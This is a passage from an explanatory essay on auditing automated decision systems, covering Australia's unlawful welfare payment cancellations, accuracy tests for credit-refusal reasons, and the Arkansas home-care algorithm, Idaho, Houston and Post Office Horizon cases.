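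Both positions go too far. A false academic reference doesn't make a rule's grade wrong, because the grades depend on DEWR's code and documents. But Deloitte used GPT-4o in the same area of work as its rule mapping, which it describes as manual, so readers can't tell how much the model influenced the grades. A language model can wrongly report that some code carries out a rule. Deloitte failed to notice an invented court quotation, so it might not have noticed an error of that kind either.

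The corrected version still contains mistakes. Its history of the defects is doubtful, and its summary gives the system's workload as 640,000 cases "per quarter average per month", which makes no sense.

The finding that DEWR could not trace many of its rules looks sound, and it has better support than the percentages. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cited Deloitte's work as confirmation, but had separately established from emails and the agencies' own answers that the law had changed and the system hadn't. DEWR accepted in its reply that neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software. The figure of 22.55% still needs a second check, which someone outside Deloitte could do by regrading a random sample of the rules by hand without seeing the original grades.

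### Compensation and the restart in October 2026

DEWR also struggled to correct the unlawful cancellations. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. Its staff therefore had to judge, sometimes more than three years later, what an official would have decided. Even perfect software records could not have shown this, because no official had properly considered these cases.

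By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of about A$873,000. In the second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach unfair and unreasonable. People who disagreed with the outcome or had suffered further losses had to find old information to support their claims. DEWR did not tell them in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payment. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

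The second report also identified a problem that checking the software's rules against the law would miss. Services Australia relied on providers for information about job seekers' circumstances, but the providers' records often lacked detail. Between July and September 2024, 61% of its findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements were due to newly disclosed information. Software can apply a lawful rule exactly and still penalize the wrong person if the provider's records leave out an illness or the loss of a home. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR use the high rate of overturned provider decisions to decide where to investigate.

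The government announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), DEWR secretary Duggan promised to restart each paused penalty only when he was satisfied that the process and software followed the law.

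On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. The cancellations the Ombudsman found unlawful remain paused. DEWR expects to resume them and the other paused penalties in early 2027, after adding more human decision-making.

Welfare groups on the department's advisory panel objected to the restart in a statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*. They said important questions remained unanswered. They also reported that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the resumed rules in one year before the pause, so an error in these rules could harm far more people than the 964 in the Ombudsman's investigation.

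The 2022 act also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards covering fairness, bias, privacy and transparency in employment services. The framework was still a draft when the penalties resumed. DEWR says it is testing and mapping every process that might affect someone's payment. Outsiders could judge that work if DEWR repeated the 2025 test on the rules behind the two resumed penalties and published each rule's grade and legal source.

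## Credit scoring: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An organization can apply a lawful rule correctly and still give people the wrong reason for the result. Lending is a good place to study this because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders that refuse someone credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. As quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, the regulation does not let a lender say only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

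The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the rule. *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can do that only if it knows why its system refused the applicant.

### How a scorecard picks its reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, a table that awards points for facts about the applicant. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a passing mark. Suppose a lender scores credit use (the share of a person's card limit they have borrowed), payment history and length of credit record, and requires 120 points out of 180. Tom Reyes, an invented applicant, has borrowed 62% of his limit, which earns 15 points. He gets 70 for payment history and 20 for a three-year record. His total is 105, so the lender refuses him.

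The software then picks one or more reason codes, the short standard statements that go into the refusal notice. It usually calculates how many points the applicant lost on each factor and picks the codes for the largest losses. The size of each loss depends on what the software compares the applicant with.

| Factor | Reyes | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who barely passed |
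|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 15 | 60 | 25 | 32 |
| Payment history | 70 | 80 | 78 | 58 |
| Length of record | 20 | 40 | 35 | 31 |
| Total | 105 | 180 | 138 | 121 |

If Reyes's points are measured against the maximum, he lost 45 on credit use, 20 on length of record and 10 on payment history, so credit use is the main reason. If they are measured against all applicants, he lost 15 on length of record, 10 on credit use and 8 on payment history, so length of record is the main reason.

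The maximum is a poor comparison because it favors factors that carry many points. The average applicant here loses 35 points on credit use, so the software would list credit use on most notices, even for applicants who do better than average on it. An auditor can check for this by counting how often each reason appears. If nearly every notice gives the same reason, the auditor should ask what the lender compares applicants with.

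The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the other with the average of those at or slightly above the passing mark. Neither uses the maximum. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

The two official methods can disagree. Compared with people who barely passed, Reyes is 17 points behind on credit use and 11 behind on length of record, but 12 ahead on payment history, so credit use is again the main reason. A lender could therefore name either factor first and cite the commentary in support.

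The disagreement does little harm if the notice gives two reasons, because every method ranks credit use and length of record in the top two. It matters more on a scorecard with twenty factors. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so the comparison can determine which factors the notice leaves out.

Reyes may learn very little even from an accurate notice. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, and the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against someone. Reyes could receive a notice that lists only "credit use" and have to guess whether he borrowed too much or too little.

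### Learned models and Shapley values

On a scorecard, each answer adds a fixed number of points, regardless of the other answers. In a learned model, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so there may be no single number of points that Reyes lost on credit use. Lenders that use such models need an attribution method, which divides the difference between two predictions among the facts that produced it.

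A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The method starts with a comparison applicant and replaces that person's facts with Reyes's, one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the result can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

contribution of a factor = average over all orders of (prediction after the replacement − prediction before it)

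Suppose Reyes applies to a second lender, whose model predicts the chance that a borrower will default. It gives the comparison applicant a 4% chance. High card use or high total debt adds 12 percentage points, but having both adds no more than having one. A short record adds 5. Reyes has all three, so the model gives him 21%. The lender refuses anyone above 17%.

Card use comes before total debt in half of the possible orders and adds 12 points in those. In the other half, total debt has already added the 12 points, so card use adds nothing. Card use and total debt therefore each have a Shapley value of 6. The short record adds 5 points in every order, so its value is 5. The three values sum to 17, the difference between Reyes and the comparison applicant.

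A notice with two reasons would name card use and total debt. Yet lowering only Reyes's card use, or only his total debt, would leave the model's estimate at 21%. A longer record alone would bring it down to 16%, and the lender would approve him. A method that changes one factor at a time would name length of record and give the other two no weight. Both methods are arithmetically correct, but Shapley values divide up the joint effect of card use and debt, while the other method identifies which single change would have helped.

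The explanation also depends on which applicants the lender compares Reyes with. If the lender uses approved people who also have short records, the starting prediction is 9%, and the explanation no longer includes length of record.

Krishna, Han and colleagues studied conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no agreed way to settle them. The researchers also compared several attribution methods on public datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most.

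A dataset that small can't show how many real refusal notices would change. A lender can find out by running two methods on last year's refusals and counting the notices that would list different reasons. It should then repeat this with one method and two comparison groups. If 30% of the notices change, the lender needs to be able to explain why it chose its method. Even if few change, the stated reasons could still be wrong, because two methods can make the same mistake.

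### Changing the stated factor and scoring again

An examiner can test the stated reasons without deciding which attribution method is best. The examiner changes the factor named in the refusal, scores the application again, and checks whether the result moves as the notice implies.

The examiner first draws a random sample of refusals and rescores each one without changes, using the stored facts and the version of the model that made the decision. If the new score differs from the original, the lender can't reconstruct its decision, and the examiner has to postpone the rest of the test. If the scores match, the examiner replaces the main stated factor with a value chosen in advance, such as the typical value among applicants who barely passed, and records the new score and decision. The examiner then does the same with each factor the notice did not name.

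Suppose an examiner tests 100 refusals. Changing the main stated factor improves the score in 91 cases and turns 55 refusals into approvals. In the other nine cases, the score stays the same or gets worse. In 23 cases, changing a factor the notice omitted would have improved the score more than changing the stated one.

The nine cases need attention first, although they may not all be errors. Reyes's second application would be among them, because lowering his card use alone has no effect. The examiner should therefore change all the stated factors together. If the score still doesn't move, the notice is probably wrong. Reyes's predicted risk falls to 9% with lower card use and lower debt, so those reasons explain much of the refusal.

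The 23 cases may break a different part of the rule. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. In some of these cases the unnamed factor will have had about as much effect as a named one, so the examiner should look first at those where its effect was much larger.

The 45 refusals that the change didn't reverse are weak evidence of anything, because an applicant may fall so far short that no single change would help. The count also depends on the replacement value. At the first lender, raising Reyes's credit use to the average of all applicants gives him 115 points, still a refusal, while using the average of those who barely passed gives him 122. An examiner who picked the value after seeing the results could make the lender look better or worse.

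Changing one fact alone can describe an applicant who couldn't exist. Card balances are part of total debt, so Reyes can't pay off his cards and still owe the same amount unless he borrows elsewhere. A learned model may also give odd results for combinations that weren't in its training data. A test should change related facts together, as they would change if the applicant actually paid off a card.

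Researchers from Stanford and the nonprofit FinRegLab used a similar test in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of explanation tools for consumer lending. They changed the factors each tool named and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. Some tools did well even on complex models, but results varied from tool to tool, so lenders can't assume a tool works just because it uses a well-known method.

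On a simple scorecard, the test should never fail if the examiner uses the lender's own comparison group, because the software picked the reasons by the same arithmetic. A failure in that case means something went wrong between the score and the letter, such as a reason code attached to the wrong factor. Even if an examiner finds no failures in 100 randomly chosen notices, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

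The test also requires access to the model. A lender that buys a score from another company can see what happens when the score changes, but not which facts about the applicant would have changed it.

### Earnest's missing reasons

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Part of the case concerned inaccurate refusal notices. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* details the allegations, which Earnest denies.

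When Earnest employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu that programmers had written into the company's database. Earnest's models weighed facts about an applicant's education, including the type of degree and the rank of the school, but at various times the menu did not include all of these. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

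Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had refused it "without insight as to why the model declined the application". This is a literal loss of comprehension, because the company had assigned someone to explain the decision without giving them the means to do it.

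Model complexity explains only part of this. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017, it included the average default rate at the applicant's college. Someone at Earnest could presumably have seen how many points an applicant lost on that factor, but an employee could not cite it in the letter if it wasn't on the menu of reasons.

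An auditor could have found the gap without testing any decisions, by listing every factor the model uses and marking those with no matching reason code. For Earnest's second system, the auditor could have counted how often the software produced no reason and sent the case to an employee. Both are leading indicators, but the count of missing codes is more convincing because a factor with no code is certain to produce a wrong or incomplete notice once it becomes a principal reason.

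The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models and to have methods for checking the accuracy of each reason on every notice. Earnest must also keep the facts and the model's prediction for each application, which an examiner would need to rescore it. Checking every notice is much stricter than testing a sample of 100, though software could do most of the checking.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that using colleges' default rates made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than White applicants. A notice that named the default rate would have passed the change-and-rescore test, but the lender would still have had to justify using that factor.

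### The Apple Card and unexplained credit limits

New York's financial regulator dealt with the two problems separately in its investigation of the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He suspected sex discrimination. A customer service agent could not explain the difference.

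Investigators tested for discrimination by analyzing the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination and reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

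The regulator asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained, and the bank identified the factors every time, such as income, debt or missed payments. But its customer service staff could not pass those explanations on. The regulator blamed the rush to launch the card, and found that the bank seemed unprepared for applicants who were surprised by the result.

Federal law did not require the bank to explain why it gave someone a low limit. As the New York State Department of Financial Services points out, lenders have to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. An auditor who looked only at refusal notices would have missed the complaint that started the investigation.

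The regulator had stronger evidence on whether the bank discriminated than on whether its stated reasons were the real ones. It concluded that the factors the bank gave were lawful and appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. However, its report does not describe changing those factors and rescoring the applications, so the stated reasons could have been plausible but not the ones that mattered most. The bank also raised two women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints. It may have been responding to bad publicity, but the increases make the original reasons look less decisive.

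An auditor could learn a lot by comparing the reasons customer service gives applicants for 50 decisions with the reasons the modeling team gives the auditor for the same 50, and counting how often the main reasons match. Goldman Sachs would probably have done badly on this test in 2019, even though it gave the regulator good answers.

### Equifax: the right reason for the wrong number

A stated reason can also accurately describe how the model reached its score but be wrong about the person. Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, Equifax, one of the three main US credit reporting companies, miscalculated some of the inputs to credit scores because of a coding fault. Equifax said that the scores of fewer than 300,000 people moved by 25 points or more, and that the fault did not change anyone's credit report. A person who was refused a loan could therefore have checked their report and found no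 error.

In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million. The order mostly concerned how Equifax handled disputes about errors in credit reports, but it also covered the faulty code.

Suppose a similar fault had recorded Tom Reyes's six-year credit record as three years long, and that a six-year record earns 35 points instead of 20. The notice gives length of record as the reason for refusal, and he did lose points for it. When the examiner lengthens the record and scores the application again, the total rises to 120 and the refusal becomes an approval. The stated reason passes the test, even though Reyes should not have been refused.

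To catch this, the examiner has to recalculate a sample of the facts from the original credit files and compare them with what the model received. A lender can also watch for sudden changes in the reasons it gives. If the share of notices that list length of credit history as a reason doubles in a week, the cause is probably a fault in the system rather than a real change in applicants' histories. This check takes little work, but it would miss a fault present from the start.

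### US law on refusal notices in late 2026

The CFPB once applied these rules explicitly to complex models. In a May 2022 circular, summarized in Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), the bureau warned that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't state why it refused someone. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. Earnest's employees allegedly picked reasons from their drop-down menu in much the same way.

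The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying duty did not depend on them. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate, with no exception for complex models. The withdrawal removed a clear statement of how the bureau read the rule, and perhaps some of the pressure to follow it.

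The bureau amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and ends liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a practice formally treats everyone alike but harms one group more. None of these changes concerns the reasons in refusal notices.

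Because of that last change, an applicant who learns from an accurate notice that a lender penalized them for their college's default rate now has less chance of challenging that factor under federal rules. The law firm Steptoe argues in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* that the risk for lenders has moved from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits, and cites the Massachusetts settlement as an example.

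Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

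Showing people the data would help with errors like the one at Equifax. A notice that says "length of record" gives Reyes no reason to suspect a mistake, but he would notice if the lender showed him a record of three years instead of six. Showing the data would help less with a wrong reason code, because a full list doesn't reveal which items mattered.

### The European right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her showed very good credit.

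In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to withhold that explanation. If its actual assessment of CK reached a different result from the one it had shown her, it must also explain why.

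An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated the same way over a year, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

It suggested instead that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Reyes's first lender could write that it would have approved him if he had borrowed less than half of his card limit, assuming that this earns him 30 points instead of 15. That is more useful to him than the words "credit use", and an examiner can easily verify it by entering the lower figure and seeing whether the system approves him.

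A lender could still choose a true statement that helps the applicant very little. It might tell Reyes that a six-year record would have been enough, which he won't have for another three years, and leave out the card balance he could pay down next month. An examiner should check whether other changes of a similar size would also have reversed the decision, and whether the lender mentioned the ones within the applicant's control.

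Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the ruling rejects such blanket exclusions. The Austrian court still has to decide CK's case, according to the press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

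An authority with that access could run the change-and-rescore test even when the applicant can't. In CK's case, it might only have needed to score her unchanged data by the method the company had described and compare the result with the one the phone operator received. That would have shown whether the explanation matched the decision.

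## Systems bought from vendors

The phone operator that refused CK a €10 contract had relied on a credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The operator made the decision, but it probably couldn't have told her how her data led to the refusal. Public agencies are in the same position when they buy software that calculates benefits or rates employees. They remain responsible for every result, but the vendor has much of the knowledge needed to explain it.

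### What a buyer may lack

Suppose Ines Holm's agency had bought its heating-allowance program. Without the source code, staff could not look up how the program averages wages. Design documents might explain why it uses payment dates, and test results would show whether the vendor had ever tested it for someone paid every four weeks. To find out which four payments the program counted for Holm, staff would need the system's logs, which the vendor may keep on its own computers.

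The agency also needs a right to be told when the program changes. If a routine update made the program average wages over six months instead of three, an agency that got no notice would keep giving applicants the old explanation. UK financial firms that use other companies' models run a similar risk, as does anyone who relies on a hosted AI model that its provider can change or withdraw.

This material is of little use without staff who can read it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), a study of lawsuits over US agencies' automated systems, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency spent close to $45 million on a fraud-detection system it built with a vendor. Officials expected automation to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the agency's staff. Most of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and the agency had made no effort to check them.

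### How Arkansas allotted home care

Arkansas pays for carers so that disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, can live at home instead of in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of care to allow, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) says federal officials had approved its new home-care program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to do this.

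InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the algorithm. A software company wrote the program that applied it, and DHS decided how many hours to assign to each result.

An assessor still asked the questions, but the program used only about 60 of the answers. It scored them and followed a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 categories, each with its own number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. Assessors could no longer add hours to compensate, and some told their clients that the computer had decided.

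*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented him, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in Arkansas's Medicaid home-care program faced cuts. Calo and Citron mistakenly describe this as nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients.

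### The errors and who found them

Some errors came from the software company, which had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes and had made a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that these errors cut hundreds of people's care hours and were discovered only through litigation. The company's president acknowledged that the company was responsible for the cerebral palsy mistake.

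Brant Fries, interRAI's president and the algorithm's author, later told the state that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of the people on the program. He denied that the omission was an error and called the choice between the two versions marginal. He thought Arkansas could reasonably keep the version without diabetes, as New York had decided to do, but DHS had not knowingly chosen that version.

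Other bad results came from the questions or the design. An assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the foot was missing. Someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia got the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. A programmer who checked the code against the design would have missed both problems, since the program was probably doing what its designers intended.

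De Liban found many of these problems by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. Fries testified that the code was 17 pages long. A determined lawyer could work through it, so DHS could have paid someone to do the same before it cut anyone's care. Nobody at the Arkansas agency had the job of understanding the program, and that was a bigger obstacle than secrecy or complexity.

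### What the trial established

Ledgerwood and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs, sued DHS in federal court on 2 May 2016. The court dismissed Ledgerwood's claim because he lacked standing at the time, and Jacobs's case went to trial on 26 October. During cross-examination, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's category by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the system had made a mistake in her case.

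According to Calo and Citron, the agency and its partners admitted under questioning that they had failed to detect the errors and often lacked the expertise to do so. Fries acknowledged that there were probably other undetected mistakes and offered no systematic way to find them. He explained that mistakes could arise because someone had to translate his logic into whatever software the vendor used. Research that supports the algorithm does not show whether a vendor has translated it correctly.

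Court records show a narrower result than the one Calo and Citron describe, in which the judge then barred DHS from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016) ruled for Jacobs on her claim that DHS had not given proper notice of its reasons, but against her on "ascertainable standards", the claim that people could not find out which standards DHS was applying. In a later order on legal fees, the court (2017) called that second claim "the core of the case".

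DHS had to rewrite its notices substantially, and it soon resumed using the algorithm. It also began listing which of a person's answers had changed since the last assessment, which helped people challenge a cut. But an agency can list changed answers without knowing why they move someone to a lower category.

### Why Arkansas could not simply switch back

Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood again, sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 a judge banned the algorithm statewide until DHS adopted it properly, because the agency had not told the public what was changing. Within days, DHS readopted the same method through an emergency rule.

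At a hearing that month, the official who had signed the justification for the emergency testified that she knew of no facts showing the danger it described, and that she knew of nobody at DHS who was aware of any. Her testimony appears in a dissenting opinion in the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The trial judge held DHS in contempt, but the majority reversed his ruling, reasoning that his order had required only a properly adopted rule and that DHS had followed the emergency procedure.

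De Liban argued that nurses could have gone back to allotting hours. A federal Medicaid official ruled that out in an email filed in court and quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state had federal approval only for this assessment tool, and the official would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". So DHS depended on a program that its staff could not explain and that it had no permission to stop using.

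The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that by October 2018, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The judge lifted the ban that month, after DHS took public comments and held five hearings. DHS replaced the algorithm in January 2019, and according to De Liban, the new system found about 30% of the people on the program ineligible for any care. Neither court had required DHS to show that it understood the software.

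### Idaho had no outside vendor to blame

Idaho's health department built its own tool for setting disabled people's care budgets. Some budgets fell by as much as 42% after the state introduced a new formula around 2011. When people asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and its lawyers questioned the employees who had worked on the tool. Each said that someone else was responsible. Calo and Citron quote the ACLU's lawyer as saying that "everybody was pointing around in a circle". More than 18% of the records behind the formula contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The department had adopted the tool knowing that up to 15% of people would not get enough money, and it never checked how many people got too little.

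Brown and colleagues add that Idaho knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year to keep up with costs but didn't do so. Full ownership gives an agency the right to inspect its software but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### Houston's teacher scores

In 2011 the Houston school district began buying ratings of its teachers from the software company SAS, which kept its method secret. The program compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average, converted the difference into a test statistic and used that to sort teachers into five levels. The district first used the ratings to award bonuses. In 2012 it set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers who were rated ineffective.

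Teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district had never verified or audited them. The district conceded that the scores might contain data-entry or coding errors, which nobody would promptly correct. Correcting one score was hard because the scores depended on each other.

In a simplified version, three teachers' classes gain 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the second teacher is average. If the third class had really gained 14, the average would be 8 and the second teacher would be below it, even though her own class had not changed. In 2017, a federal court described the system's "house-of-cards" fragility.

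An Arkansas official with the handbook and a week to work on it could have worked out Jacobs's category. Houston's district staff could not have recalculated any teacher's rating, even with more training, because the calculation required SAS's method and other teachers' data.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The UK Post Office depended on its supplier, Fujitsu, for evidence from its branch accounting system, Horizon. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office held the people running the branches responsible and prosecuted hundreds of them. It had to ask Fujitsu for the detailed record of what had happened in a branch, and its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra.

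The Post Office also relied on a Fujitsu engineer to tell criminal courts that the system worked. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the engineer had not disclosed faults he knew about. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing, but the High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu could do this.

Dependence on Fujitsu does not excuse the Post Office. The public inquiry found, in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The Post Office kept insisting that the data was accurate. As with Robodebt, part of the problem was how people acted on what they knew. An auditor could still have counted the prosecutions in which the Post Office had never requested the detailed record.

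### Measuring the problem with public-records requests

Outsiders can test agencies through public-records requests, without waiting for a lawsuit. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 US states, asking state and local bodies about six predictive programs used in areas such as policing, child protection and pretrial release. They wanted to know what policy choices each program contained and how well it worked.

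Of the agencies that sent Brauneis and Goodman documents, only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the rules its program used and substantial detail about how its developers had arrived at them. The agencies' own lack of information was a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy, which Brauneis and Goodman, like many people, had expected to be the main one. Agencies often had no adequate records of what they wanted the program to achieve or how they had tested it, and vendors had not given them enough information about its development.

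A failed request is an imperfect sign that an agency no longer understands its program. The records office may not have asked the people who run the program, or may have withheld documents that exist. Anyone who repeats the exercise should count refusals separately from replies that the agency holds no such document, because only the second suggests that the agency's own staff couldn't explain the program. Asking for a few specific items, such as the latest test report, would make the two easier to tell apart.

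### Questions to put to the buyer

An auditor with access to the agency can test it more directly by picking 20 past decisions at random and asking staff to work out each result from the person's recorded answers and the designer's published rules, without contacting the vendor. If a fault affects 19% of cases, as the diabetes omission reportedly did, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected case. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is only 18%, so staff should also recalculate cases with unusual features.

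Staff should not use the vendor's own description of the rules for this test. If that description had also left out diabetes, the staff's answers would have matched the program's, and both would have been wrong.

The time an answer takes also matters, because a correct answer is no use to the person affected if it arrives after the deadline for an appeal. Jacobs's lawyers sued in May and learned in late October that the state had miscalculated her hours, even though the trial court had moved quickly. The court awarded them fees for 378.9 hours of work, half of what they had requested. Fries needed only a break in the proceedings to check her category. For each question it sends to a vendor, an agency should log when it asked, when the answer came and whether anyone on its own staff could check it.

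An auditor can also test for the kind of circular finger-pointing seen in Idaho by asking ten factual questions, such as where the cost figures come from, and following each referral until someone answers or the trail returns to a person already asked. The number of unanswered questions is a simple measure of how much knowledge the agency and its vendors have lost between them.

Appeal results are harder to interpret, because an appeal can't uncover a mistake in a calculation if the person hearing it can't check that calculation. In Arkansas, nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. In Idaho, according to the ACLU's lawyer, hearing officials said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the tool's result.

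Nebraska introduced another interRAI tool in 2025 and cut funding for nearly 600 of about 3,400 people, while about a quarter moved to a higher level. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the state had closed 107 appeals by the end of January 2026 without reversing any decision. The lack of reversals is weaker evidence of a problem than it appears, because 46 of the appeals ended without a ruling, some because the state had adjusted the assessment before the hearing.

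During an appeal, one father's lawyer asked whether the corrections they had discussed would restore the son's former level, and officials said no. Those officials may have been able to calculate the effect, which DHS staff in Arkansas apparently could not do. An auditor should therefore ask hearing officials to show which answers would have changed the result, and treat a low success rate for appeals as a reason to ask.

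### What the contract should secure

Auditors can read the contract before anything goes wrong. Each term below would help the buyer answer a different kind of question, but each can fail in practice.

| Contract term | What the buyer could do with it | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the installed version, with the right to run a copy | Recalculate a decision or try out a change | Nobody on staff can run it |
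| Written rules, with the legal basis for each | State and justify a rule | The vendor updates the code but not the document |
| Test cases and results | See which situations the vendor tried | The vendor tested only the situations it thought of |
| Records of individual cases | Find out what happened to one person | Fees or limits discourage requests |
| Notice before every change | Repeat the tests before the change goes live | The notice is too vague to act on |
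| A deadline for answering questions | Reply to someone in time for an appeal | The buyer cannot check the answer |

The auditor should then ask when the buyer last used each right, because a district that has the right to inspect its vendor's tests but has never asked for them knows no more about them than a district without that right.

### Confidentiality

Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. A company that sells the same program to many agencies could lose business if competitors copied it. It may also worry that applicants who know the formula will shape their answers to fit it, although some of that is legitimate. Holm, for example, would have done nothing wrong by waiting a month to apply. The commercial argument is weaker when the public has already paid for the work, as it did when Fries developed the first version of RUGs with a $7 million federal grant.

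Fries defended the algorithm's complexity more than its secrecy. He compared it to his washing machine, which isn't simple either, and said that people would at some point have to trust the experts who designed the algorithm. But most people can tell whether their washing machine works, while neither Jacobs nor DHS could tell from the number of hours she received whether the program had placed her in the right category.

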